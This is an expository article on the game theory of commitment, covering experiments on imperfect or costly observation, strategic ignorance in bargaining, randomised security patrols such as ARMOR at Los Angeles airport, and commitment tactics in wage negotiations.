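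Bagwell had worked out the mixed equilibria of his own example but gave them little weight. This is understandable, given how the players would have to behave. The leader would have to break their commitment occasionally, at exactly the right rate, despite gaining nothing from it. The follower would have to randomize with nearly even odds after an unexpected signal.

### The Berlin experiment

Huck and Müller ran their test at Humboldt University in Berlin in January and February 1998. They assigned 40 economics undergraduates to each of three versions of the game, with signal errors of 0, 1 and 10%. Half played as leaders and half as followers, and they kept their roles for five rounds without meeting the same opponent twice.

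In the versions with error, leaders wrote their move on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The experimenters wrote a signal on the outside and sealed the envelope. In the 10% error version, they wrote the wrong move if the chip was numbered 91 to 100. The follower chose a reply before opening the envelope. Play in the 10% version was still changing after five rounds, so Huck and Müller added a ten-round session with 22 more students.

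| Signal error | Rounds | Both played S | Both played C | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 69% | 22% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 74% | 13% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 47% | 40% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 61% | 24% | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Bagwell's equilibrium, both players choose C whenever there is any chance of error. Play came close to this only at the start of the sessions with a 10% error, when most leaders played C. With experience, leaders moved towards S. Leaders did slightly better with a 1% error than with perfect observation. Huck and Müller attribute this partly to boredom among students who immediately understood the simpler game and began to vary their moves for the sake of it.

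Followers mostly believed the signal. They played C after only 16 of just over 200 S signals, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they always play C. The mixed equilibrium describes them only a little better. When the signal is wrong 10% of the time, followers in that equilibrium should play S after 37.5% of C signals, but in the two sessions with that error rate they did so after only 10 of 84 (12%). They had good reason to believe the signal, because leaders played C in 49% of cases in the shorter session and 29% in the longer one, far more often than the signal was wrong.

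In their working paper of April 1998, Huck and Müller ran their own tests on the last rounds only and could not reject the hypothesis that leaders were playing the mixed equilibrium. They had too few C signals in those rounds to say much about followers. The journal version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), refers to four versions of the game and keeps the finding that experienced players' behavior does not support Bagwell's result, but its abstract no longer mentions support for the mixed equilibrium.

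Huck and Müller chose the payoffs so that fairness would matter little. No outcome gives both players the same, and the two main outcomes are about equally unequal. With only two moves each, the students also could not compromise. Güth, Müller and Spiegel gave each side 20 possible outputs in *Noisy leadership* (2006). Hildenbrand's survey of these experiments, *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (2010), reports that their results resembled those from the markets described above, where followers saw the leader's output without error. In markets like those in *Noisy leadership*, the followers' resistance appears to limit the leader's gains more than errors in the signal do.

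### Paying to look

A follower may also have to pay to see the leader's move perfectly, for example by hiring an investigator. Suppose a look costs 0.10 in the Berlin game. A follower who is certain of the leader's move will not pay to confirm it, and a leader who knows that nobody is looking will play C. Felix Várdy proved in 2004 that the value of commitment disappears in every pure equilibrium of such games, however small the cost.

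Here too, a mixed equilibrium preserves the leader's advantage. If the leader plays C one time in 16, a follower who plays S without looking loses 1.60 one time in 16, an average of 0.10, which equals the cost of looking. If the follower looks half the time, the leader averages 4.80 from either action, because S brings 4.80, while C brings 3.20 when the follower looks and 6.40 when the follower does not.

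Morgan and Várdy (2004), in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, found that leaders kept most of the value of commitment when followers could observe the leader's move at low cost, and lost it when the cost was high.

Morgan and Várdy returned to the theory in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013). They showed that in many standard games, including competition on quantity and on price, a small cost of looking leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if the follower could not look at all. The mixed equilibrium does not restore the value of commitment in markets like those in the last section. A firm that can choose any output has a single most profitable one, however often its rival looks, so it has no reason to randomise and its rival learns nothing by looking. They also showed that commitment regains its value if players are only boundedly rational,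 so that they choose better moves more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes.

The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can pay to see. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy studied competitions for a prize. If the follower can pay to see how hard the leader has tried, the value of commitment vanishes, whatever the cost. If the follower can instead pay to see how effective the leader's effort was, the leader keeps the full value of commitment, provided the cost is low enough. Effectiveness depends partly on luck, so the follower cannot work it out in advance.

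In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024), Pelosse lets the follower choose how precisely to observe the leader's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. A defendant in a lawsuit, for example, can choose how much to spend investigating the plaintiff's case. At a precision of 0.7, the follower has a 70% chance of seeing the leader's real effort and a 30% chance of seeing a random substitute, and cannot tell which it is. Higher precision costs more, and perfect precision costs infinitely much. If the leader is the favourite, meaning the player more likely to win when both move at once, there is a mixed equilibrium in which the leader earns more than if the follower saw the effort perfectly. Every equilibrium in which the leader's effort is predictable gives the same result as simultaneous moves. In Morgan and Várdy's contests, the follower can only look perfectly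 or not at all, and Pelosse attributes the difference in results to this.

### Doubt about the leader

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argued that all the negative results assume the follower has no doubt about what the leader will do. Looking is worthless only under that assumption. In practice, a follower is rarely so sure of the leader's costs, beliefs or good sense. If looking could change the follower's reply, it has some value, and the leader then has a chance to gain from commitment.

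Giovanni Maggi had already studied one source of such doubt in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999), where the leader has private information, such as the leader's own costs. In a variation on the Berlin game, suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time and 5% of leaders have private reasons to play C whatever happens. If all the other leaders play S, a C signal is about five times as likely to come from one of the 5% as from an error. The follower therefore acts on the signal, and the other leaders do best to play S and earn about 4.77. There is still an equilibrium in which every leader plays C, but the leader's best outcome no longer requires anyone to randomise.

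If only 0.5% of leaders had such reasons, a C signal would more often be an error, and the follower would go back to ignoring it. The follower will act on the signal only if he doubts the leader more than the signal. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer show that commitment can keep some value when there is doubt about the leader, but a tiny doubt does not guarantee this.

In their own example, two firms choose quantities, and the follower sometimes gets no information about the leader's choice but never gets wrong information. If both choose the moderate quantity, each earns 6. If the leader produces more and the follower produces less, the leader earns 7 and the follower 2. If the follower produces less when the leader actually chose the moderate quantity, the leader earns 10.

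Suppose a follower who has seen nothing expects the larger quantity and gives way. A leader who produces the larger quantity then earns 7. A leader who produces the moderate quantity earns 6 if the follower has seen it and 10 if not. The larger quantity is therefore the better choice only if the follower has at least a three-quarters chance of seeing what the leader produces. If the chance is two thirds or less, the only pure equilibrium is for both to produce the moderate quantity. A leader can thus benefit from a commitment that the follower might miss, provided the follower is likely enough to see it.

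### Making oneself unavailable

If a leader's commitment works only if the follower sees it, the follower can sometimes defeat it by not looking. Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a threat cannot influence someone it does not reach, so a player may gain by becoming unreachable. A company that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency no longer has to hear its debtors' pleas or threats. For a related reason, a voter who cannot prove how they voted is of little use to a vote buyer.

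In the first of Schelling's games described above, Row's threat to answer I with ii leaves Column with 1 if the threat is binding and Column hears it. Suppose instead that Column cannot receive messages and Row knows this. Row could then only lose by committing to the threat, so Row does not commit. Column plays I and gets 2, and Row answers with i and gets 1.

If Row does not know that Column is out of reach, Row may bind itself anyway. Column, having heard nothing, plays I, so Row has to answer ii and both get 0. Schelling therefore added the condition that the opponent must recognise the ignorance and take it into account. Refusing to look is a commitment and, like any other, it fails if the other side cannot see it.

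Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, tested this in Copenhagen. Two players, A and B, claim shares of 100 points. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. A claims first. If B sees the claim, B does best to accept whatever is left, so A should claim nearly everything. If B cannot see it and A knows this, it is as if they claimed at the same time, and an equal split is the natural outcome.

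In one version, B decided in advance whether to see A's claim, and A learned what B had decided. In a second, B decided in advance but A did not learn the decision. In a third, B decided only after A had made a claim. Each of the 180 participants played one of these versions for 15 rounds.

| | B chose to look | B's average earnings after looking | B's average earnings without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
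| A knows B's decision | 29% | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| A does not know it | 82% | 33.7 | 21.4 |
| B decides after A's claim | 89% | 34.6 | 25.9 |

When A knew that B would not look, about nine in ten A players claimed exactly 50. When A could not know this, A claimed about 60 on average, B claimed 49 without looking, and both often got nothing. In this game, not looking raised B's earnings by about 15 points if A knew about it and lowered them by about 12 points if A did not.

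B's ignorance did not hurt A either. In theory, A gets nearly all the points when B looks, but in the experiment A earned 46 on average whether or not B looked. When B looked, A claimed more, and B sometimes responded by claiming so much that neither got anything. The two agreed in 93% of cases when B refused to look and in 76% when B chose to look.

People took time to discover the advantage of not looking. More than 60% of B players looked in the early rounds and fewer than 15% towards the end. They learned much faster to look in the two versions where looking helped them. Poulsen suggested that people come to the laboratory in the habit of treating information as good, which serves them well in most decisions. Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, also concluded that people learn to avoid the information, but only slowly.

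### Ignorance as an excuse

Other experiments use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum and a responder accepts or leaves both with nothing. Poulsen and Tan (2007) let the responder commit to a smallest acceptable offer, while the proposer decided whether to learn what it was. A responder who is sure that the proposer will look should demand almost everything. Responders raised their minimums when proposers could look, but much less than the theory predicts. A third of the proposers chose not to know and offered half. They decided at the same time as the responders, so refusing to look could not influence the minimum and only kept them from adjusting their offer to it.

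*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011), which appeared in a journal in 2013 as *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, studies a game in which the proposer could avoid learning how an offer would affect the responder. The proposer chose between options A and B, and A always paid the proposer more. Half the time, A was also better for the responder. In the other half, A gave the proposer €6 and the responder €1, while B divided the money almost equally. The responder always knew which case applied.

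Conrads and Irlenbusch ran several versions with 592 participants in Cologne. In the case where interests conflicted, 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept A when the proposer knew the facts, compared with 15 of 16 when the proposer had no way to know. This supported Schelling's view that an uninformed bargainer can do better. The advantage probably came more from fairness than from bargaining power, because responders had no reason to suspect bad intentions.

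Ignorance worked less well when the proposer had chosen it. When proposers could find out at no cost, 24% declined to. In the conflicting case, 7 of 12 responders (58%) accepted A from a proposer who had chosen ignorance, compared with 14 of 35 (40%) when the proposer had looked. With such small numbers, the difference could be due to chance.

In another version, proposers' attempts to find out failed half the time, so responders could not tell whether their ignorance was deliberate. Responders accepted 68% of the unfavourable offers from uninformed proposers and 40% of those from informed ones, though the difference was only weakly significant. When responders could not learn whether the proposer had looked, only 12% of proposers stayed ignorant. Some proposers seem to have wanted an excuse that responders could see.

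Responders may also avoid information. *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers* describes a 2024 experiment in which responders could ignore free information about how unequal an offer was. Someone who would feel bound to reject an insulting offer can keep the money by not finding out how unequal it is. But this helps only after the proposer has made the offer. A proposer who expected it could make a worse offer, so this ignorance lacks the strategic advantage that Schelling described.

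### When being uninformed hurts both sides

Player B in Poulsen's game could refuse to look and still claim 50 points, but a responder who can only approve or reject a proposal has no such protection. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) modelled a proposer who privately knows which policies are possible. The responder often cannot judge the policy on offer, as when a legislature votes on a complicated treaty.

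In one example, a policy gives the proposer a random amount *x*, which averages 1, and gives the responder 2 − *x*. A randomly chosen policy would benefit both on average, but the proposer picks the one that gives them the most. With three policies to choose from, the proposer gets 1.83 on average and the responder gets 0.17. With four, the proposer gets 2.08 and the responder loses 0.08, which is worse than having no policy. A responder who can never judge proposals should therefore reject them all when the proposer has four or more to choose from.

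The responder does better if there is some chance of being informed. Suppose the proposer has eight policies and the responder can judge the proposal a quarter of the time. If uninformed responders always approved, the proposer would too often offer a policy that harmed them. If they always rejected, the proposer would have reason to offer only policies that suited both sides, and uninformed responders would then do better to approve. In equilibrium, uninformed responders randomise, approving only about 17% of proposals. About 84% of the time, the proposer offers a policy that benefits both sides, yet only 34% of proposals pass.

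The proposer earns 0.58 on average and the responder 0.10. If the proposer could commit to offering only policies that benefit both sides, the proposer would earn 1.47 and the responder 0.53. Even picking the policy at random would give the proposer 0.90 and the responder 1.03. Both sides can also gain if the responder is informed more often, mainly because more of the good proposals then pass. Ali and colleagues suggest that Woodrow Wilson might have met less suspicion in 1919 if he had involved the Senate in designing the Treaty of Versailles.

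### Committing to forget

A player who already has information cannot refuse to look at it, but may be able to give it up. Standard game theory assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) explored what would change if a player could take a pill that erased chosen memories. The other players see the player take the pill, and the player remembers taking it.

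Their first application is a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in selling information. Buyers want to inspect the information before paying, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Suppose a secret formula is worth 100 to a buyer if it is genuine and nothing if it is fake, and half the formulas for sale are fake. A buyer who cannot inspect the formula will pay at most 50, and a seller who could get 60 for a genuine one elsewhere will refuse that price.

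Now suppose the buyer can visibly commit to forgetting the formula unless they buy it. The seller can safely show it and ask for 80. If the formula is genuine, the buyer pays, since refusing would mean forgetting it, and each side gains 20. The buyer has given up only the chance to take the formula for free, which the seller would never have allowed.

Schlegel and Sun describe similar gains in bargaining. A negotiator may hold out for a long time to keep a reputation for stubbornness, but one who will forget earlier offers cannot build that reputation, so the two sides may agree sooner.

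People cannot forget on command, and a promise to forget is hard to check. Schlegel and Sun think an AI agent could do better by reading the information inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that lets outsiders verify which program is running. The program could then delete everything if the parties did not reach a deal. This commitment depends on the security of the environment. Researchers have recovered secrets from such systems by measuring a program's timing and memory use, and a single hidden copy would make the forgetting worthless.

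## Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a computer program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints, and in November to decide which terminals to send bomb-sniffing dogs to. ARMOR, short for Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes, draws each schedule at random, using probabilities that researchers at the University of Southern California derived from game theory. The police commit to a mixed strategy, so an attacker who watches the airport can learn how often they guard each place but cannot tell where they will be tomorrow.

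### What ARMOR does

The airport was the fifth busiest in the United States, and the authorities had arrested several people for plotting to attack it. The police could not guard every road and terminal at once. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), they previously ran one checkpoint a day, kept it in place all day and moved it in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who watched long enough could work out which roads would have no checkpoint on a given date. The sequence was also not based on which roads led to the most valuable targets.

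Officers tell the program the number of checkpoints or dog teams, the time slots and the number of days to plan. Security experts supplied its formulas for the payoffs, which depend on factors such as passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attacker would get. The program also uses a list of attacker types, from amateurs to well-funded terrorists, and an estimate of how likely each type is.

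ARMOR then works out how often the police should use each possible combination of posts. Pita, Jain and colleagues' *Deployed ARMOR Protection* gives an example with two checkpoints and three roads, A, B and C, where C leads to little of value. The program would likely place the checkpoints on A and B 70% of the time, and on each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. It draws one combination at random for each time slot and shows the schedule in a spreadsheet.

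Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, for instance after a tip-off. Frequent overrides would destroy the randomness, so the program warns officers when they forbid a combination it was very likely to choose or force one it was very unlikely to choose. Officers disliked the first schedules for dog patrols because they were so detailed, and preferred a looser plan that let them react to events.

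### The value of committing to probabilities

Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (2011) uses a small game to show why a leader may want to randomise. In each pair of payoffs, the leader's is listed first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always gives the leader 1 more than Down, so if both choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, the follower plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2.

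Suppose the leader instead commits to playing Up with probability *p* and Down otherwise. The follower gets *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so it plays Right when *p* is below one half. The leader then averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Playing Up 49% of the time gives the leader 2.49, and playing it half the time gives 2.5. If the leader plays Up more often than that, the follower switches to Left and the leader gets at most 1.

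When the probability is exactly one half, the follower is indifferent. Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower chooses what the leader prefers, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumption matters little here, because the leader can get as close to 2.5 as they like without it, by choosing a probability just below one half. If an indifferent follower chose Left instead, the leader would get only 0.5 at one half. The leader would have no best commitment, because from any probability below one half they could do better by moving slightly closer to it.

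The value of commitment is 1.5 if the leader can randomise and 1 if not. The follower gets 1 when both players choose at once but 0.5 against the leader's best mixed commitment. In *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) worked out when commitment leaves the follower in a game of this size worse off than in every Nash equilibrium.

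Commitment does not always hurt the follower. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus for the traveller who claimed less and a penalty for the one who claimed more. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that if one traveller commits to the best mixed strategy, both get the same payoff, close to the best they could achieve together.

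The leader in the small game would also like to cheat, because once the follower has settled on Right, playing Up every time would bring 3 instead of 2.5. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the usual reason why the police can be held to their probabilities. The police choose a schedule every day, while an attacker can watch for a long time before acting once, and would eventually notice if the police changed how often they guarded each place.

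### How good the best commitment is, and how to find it

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the same game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player their part, and each player does best to follow the advice.

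The leader does at least as well by committing as in any Nash equilibrium, because they can commit to the strategy they would play in that equilibrium. The follower then chooses a best response and, if there are several, the one the leader likes most.

Conitzer and Korzhyk give a short proof that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. They consider a leader who draws a combination of actions at random, advises the follower on the follower's part and commits to carrying out the leader's own. Finding the leader's best plan of this kind is the same problem as finding the leader's best correlated equilibrium, without the condition that the leader's part be in the leader's interest at the time. Dropping that condition cannot make the best solution worse. They also show that the leader loses nothing by always giving the follower the same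 advice, which turns the plan into an ordinary mixed commitment.

A leader who can commit only to a single action has no such guarantee. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who has to announce a move first always loses. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that, except in games with certain kinds of ties, a best commitment that beats every Nash equilibrium always involves randomising.

In 2006, Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method for finding the best commitment. For each of the follower's actions, it finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make the follower want to choose that action. Each of these problems is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In the small game, the follower chooses Right only if *p* is at most one half, and the leader's best result is then 2.5. The follower chooses Left only if *p* is at least one half, and the leader's best result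 is then 1. The leader therefore chooses the strategy that gives 2.5.

The problem is much harder with several types of attacker, because each type may respond differently. For the dog patrols, an attacker had eight options: attack one of seven terminals or not attack. Four types therefore give 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of responses, and the older method needs a separate linear program for each. ARMOR's designers wrote an algorithm that handles all the types in one larger program. In their tests, it solved the problem with four types within 80 seconds, while the older method could not solve it for more than two types in 20 minutes.

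### Attackers who may not be watching

A hypothetical airport has one dog team and two terminals. An attacker who strikes the large terminal while the dogs are elsewhere gains 3, and the police lose 6. At the small terminal, the attacker gains 1 and the police lose 2. If the dogs are at the terminal under attack, the attacker loses 1 and the police lose nothing.

| Time dogs spend at large terminal | Attacker's payoff at large terminal | Attacker's payoff at small terminal | Attacker strikes | Police payoff |
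|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 | 1 | Small | −2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | Large | −3 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 | Small (tie) | −1.33 |

Randomising with equal odds is worse for the police than always guarding the large terminal. The police do best by committing to guard the large terminal two thirds of the time, which makes the two targets equally attractive to an attacker.

Now suppose the attacker cannot observe the police, so both effectively choose at once. In the Nash equilibrium, the police still spend two thirds of their time at the large terminal. The attacker strikes that terminal a quarter of the time, and the police's average payoff is −1.5. Commitment raises that payoff by 0.17 but doesn't change how the police should divide their time.

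*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines games in which a defender guards targets and an attacker chooses one to strike. It shows that any best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the defender if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover only some of them. Airport checkpoints and dog teams meet this condition because each covers one place at a time. The police can therefore plan for an attacker who has watched them carefully, without losing anything if the attacker has not.

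Air marshals, the armed officers who travel undercover on American flights, do not meet the condition because they have to fly complete tours. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a marshal can cover flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4, and the attacker is interested only in flights 1 and 2. If the attacker strikes flight 1, the defender's payoff is 10 with a marshal on board and 9 without. If the attacker strikes flight 2, the payoff is −2 with a marshal on board and −3 without.

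Covering the first tour more often deters the attacker from flight 1 faster than from flight 2. The defender's best commitment is to cover that tour only half the time, so that the attacker still chooses flight 1 and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker cannot observe the commitment, the marshal has no reason to spend time on flights that nobody will attack, and so always covers the first tour. The attacker then strikes flight 2, and the defender gets −2.

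In principle, a marshal could fix this by travelling as an ordinary passenger on one leg of the tour. But the marshal would have to commit to doing nothing during a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe it.

The match between the two solutions can also fail if the attacker strikes several targets at once. In another example, the defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker strikes two. The defender loses 11 from an attack on target 1 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. For each of the other targets, the losses are 3 and 0. If the attacker can see the defender's probabilities, the defender should guard target 1 two thirds of the time, because this steers both attacks to the other targets. The defender then loses 5 on average. If the attacker cannot see the probabilities, guarding target 1 does not deter an attack there and reduces the loss by only 1, so the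 defender leaves it open and loses 12.5 on average.

In Korzhyk and colleagues' simulations with a single attack, the best commitment was almost always a Nash strategy, even when guards had to cover fixed sets of targets. With several attacks, the best commitment was often not a Nash strategy.

### When only part of the patrol is visible

Attackers may be able to see uniformed officers but not those in plain clothes. Conitzer modelled this by sorting the leader's actions into groups. The follower can learn how often the leader chooses from each group, but cannot tell apart the actions within it. The leader can therefore build a reputation for how often it chooses from each group, but within a group it will always choose the action that benefits it most.

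In his example, the leader has four actions and the follower has two. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Leader plays b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leader plays d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays a, the follower plays B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader plays a half the time and b half the time, the follower plays A, and the leader gets 6.5.

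Now suppose the follower cannot tell a from b, or c from d. The leader can no longer credibly promise to play b, because a always pays more and looks the same to the follower. But the leader can still promise to play c or d some of the time, and d gives the follower a reason to choose A. In the best solution, the leader plays a and d half the time each. The follower has to split evenly between A and B, because the leader would otherwise prefer c to d. The leader gets 3.5, more than without commitment but much less than with full commitment.

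Conitzer found no general rule for how much a leader gains from commitment when the follower can distinguish only some of the leader's actions. In some games he constructed, making just two actions indistinguishable destroys nearly all the value of commitment. In others, the leader gets nearly all of that value if the follower can tell just two groups of actions apart. In randomly generated games, moving from one group to two gave the leader most of the benefit.

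Finding the leader's best strategy is computationally hard even when each group has only two actions. It becomes easy if a trusted mediator privately advises both players and later reveals the advice it gave the leader. In one of Conitzer's games, adding such a mediator raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 6.33. This arrangement works only if the leader does not know the follower's advice, which makes it another case of a player gaining by being visibly uninformed. A leader who knew that advice could exploit the follower undetected, so the follower would ignore the mediator.

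### The evidence

ARMOR's designers first compared its schedules with ones that gave every option an equal chance. With one checkpoint and a particular mix of two attacker types, ARMOR's schedule scored −1.72 and the equal-chance schedule −2.11. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored better than six on an equal-chance schedule. These scores come from the same model that produced ARMOR's schedules, so ARMOR was almost certain to score higher. They show how much the weighting matters if the model is right.

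The results do not depend much on some of the model's assumptions. The probabilities barely changed when the designers varied the share of each attacker type between 10% and 90%. When Taylor and colleagues made every successful attack four times as damaging to the police, the schedules changed slightly or not at all. The police also did almost as well when they assumed that attackers who were indifferent between options would choose at random or do what hurt the police most.

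Real attackers may not choose their best option. Taylor and colleagues summarise laboratory experiments in which volunteers played a game of stealing gold guarded by pirates. The volunteers knew the payoffs and earned money according to their success. Different groups saw the pirates' strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. In every condition, ARMOR's strategy did better than guarding each target with equal probability, often by a wide margin. Strategies designed to exploit people's mistakes did even better against some of the volunteers.

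The two-terminal example shows why the police might plan for mistakes. If they guard the large terminal exactly two thirds of the time, they lose 1.33 against a perfect attacker and 2 against one who picks the large terminal by mistake. If they guard it 70% of the time, those losses become 1.40 and 1.80. The experiments used volunteers, so they cannot show how a terrorist would choose.

The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, officers found guns in seven stops at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, leading to five arrests. One car held 22 guns. Taylor and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate. But nobody knows how many guns got past the checkpoints, or how many of the people carrying them meant to attack the airport. The police had also received more money and gone from one checkpoint a day to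 several, so they would probably have found more guns even with the old fixed sequence.

Other support comes from users and outside experts. Officers rarely changed ARMOR's schedules, and a senior police officer told Congress that the airport was safer partly because of the system. Israeli experts judged it a key part of the airport's defences. Television and newspaper coverage may also have helped deter attackers, who could not predict the schedule even if they knew about ARMOR. However, Taylor and colleagues include some of ARMOR's designers, and expert opinion cannot show how many attacks the system prevented.

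Attacks on airports are so rare that counting them would show little about how well patrols work. If an airport would suffer one attack every ten years on average, and better patrols halved that rate, the chance of a decade without an attack would rise from 37% to 61%. Ten quiet years would therefore be only weak evidence that the patrols work. Deterred attackers leave no record, and switching the system on and off to compare results could put lives at risk.

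Taylor and colleagues point out that researchers who study credit card fraud have an easier task. Fraud is common, companies often find out afterwards which transactions were fraudulent, and they can test several detection methods on the same data.

The same approach spread to other agencies. The Federal Air Marshal Service began a pilot of a related system, IRIS, in October 2009. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues report in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* that the US Coast Guard was using another, PROTECT, to schedule its patrols in the port of Boston and was introducing it in New York. By 2016, the applications Conitzer listed also included fare inspections on public transport and ranger patrols against poachers.

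Adoption shows that agencies found the systems useful enough to try, but it is weak evidence that they reduced attacks. Fare dodging and poaching are better tests because both happen often enough to count. But rangers find snares only where they patrol, so a new schedule can change the number they find without changing the number that poachers set. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare similar areas that rangers searched equally hard, with and without the new schedule.

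## Final demands in bargaining

In a negotiation, both sides can usually commit, whereas an attacker who studies an airport's patrols can only respond to them. Either side may announce a final demand and arrange things so that accepting less would hurt it. This pushes the other side to give way, unless it has made its own final demand.

In Schelling's example, union leaders make their demand final by stirring up their members before wage talks. They want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60. Once the members believe that only an incompetent negotiator would get much less than $2, management must either pay it or face a strike that the leaders can no longer prevent.

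The leaders have pledged their reputation, but the pledge binds them only if the members learn both the opening demand and the final settlement. Otherwise nobody can blame the leaders for retreating. Schelling expected a negotiator without an audience to try to exclude the other side's audience. If both sides feared deadlock, they might agree to negotiate in secret.

A committed negotiator may need a way to retreat without looking weak. For example, the union could accept fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly wage, so members cannot tell how far the deal fell short of $2. Schelling advised an opponent who wants a deal to help find such an excuse and not to treat the concession as a surrender. However, if management can see the excuse in advance, it has less reason to believe that the original demand is final.

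Schelling also warned that both sides might bind themselves to incompatible demands, as when two people say "cross my heart" at once but name different prices. Bargaining by post increases this risk, because each may sign a binding letter without knowing whether the other already has. Two computer programs that committed at the same instant would have the same problem.

### When both sides try

In a constructed example, two players divide 10. Each may try to commit to taking everything, and each attempt holds with probability one half. If only one player's attempt holds, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both hold, the talks fail and both get nothing. If neither holds, they split the 10 equally. The table shows each player's expected payoff, with player 1's first.

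| | Player 2 tries | Player 2 does not try |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 tries | 3.75, 3.75 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| Player 1 does not try | 2.5, 7.5 | 5, 5 |

Trying to commit raises player 1's payoff from 5 to 7.5 if player 2 does not try, and from 2.5 to 3.75 if player 2 also tries. The same is true for player 2, so both try. Each then expects 3.75 instead of the 5 they would get if neither tried, and a quarter of negotiations fail. If only player 1 could try, the value of commitment would be 2.5, and player 2 would lose the same amount.

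More reliable commitment devices leave both players worse off. If each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*, each player still does better by trying, but the talks fail with probability *q*² and each player expects to receive 5(1 − *q*²). When *q* is 90%, 81% of negotiations fail and each player expects 0.95.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a model of this kind in 2008. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), both negotiators in that model demand the whole prize, although each is rational and knows everything relevant about the other. An earlier version, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), considered commitments that always hold but cost a little to make. It has two equilibria in pure strategies. In each, one player commits and takes everything, and the other does not commit because doing so would cost something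 and gain nothing.

If neither player has a reason to be the one who gives way, they randomise. Suppose a binding demand for all 10 costs 0.1 to make. If the other player commits with probability *p*, committing brings 10(1 − *p*) − 0.1 on average and holding back brings 5(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 98%, so both players commit, and the talks fail, 96% of the time. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only way to avoid costly conflict was for one side to have much more authority than the other.

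### The price of backing down

In these examples, chance decides whether a commitment holds. A real negotiator who regrets a demand can usually retreat, but with consequences such as an angry membership or a lost election. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains that the union's tactic strengthens it only if these consequences are severe enough. If the leaders could survive a retreat, management can hold out for one.

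*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo 1996) models bargaining in which each player announces a demand and loses something by retreating from it, and both know how much. In the only equilibrium, a player's share rises with the loss they would take on each further step back. In a hypothetical example, two players divide 10. Player 1 loses 1 for every unit by which their share falls short of their demand, while player 2 can retreat without loss. As in Muthoo's model, they settle incompatible demands by the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of their gains.

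Suppose both players ask for 5 and player 1 then raises the demand to 5.5. If player 1 retreated, the gains would be 4.5 and 5, with a product of 22.5. If player 2 retreated, they would be 5.5 and 4.5, with a product of 24.75. The second product is larger, so player 2 gives way and player 1 gains by asking for more. Raising the demand stops being worthwhile once player 1 has twice as much as player 2, so the equilibrium demands are 6.67 and 3.33. These add up to 10, so neither player has to retreat and no deal fails. When both players know what each would lose by retreating, commitment changes how the gains are divided without reducing the total.

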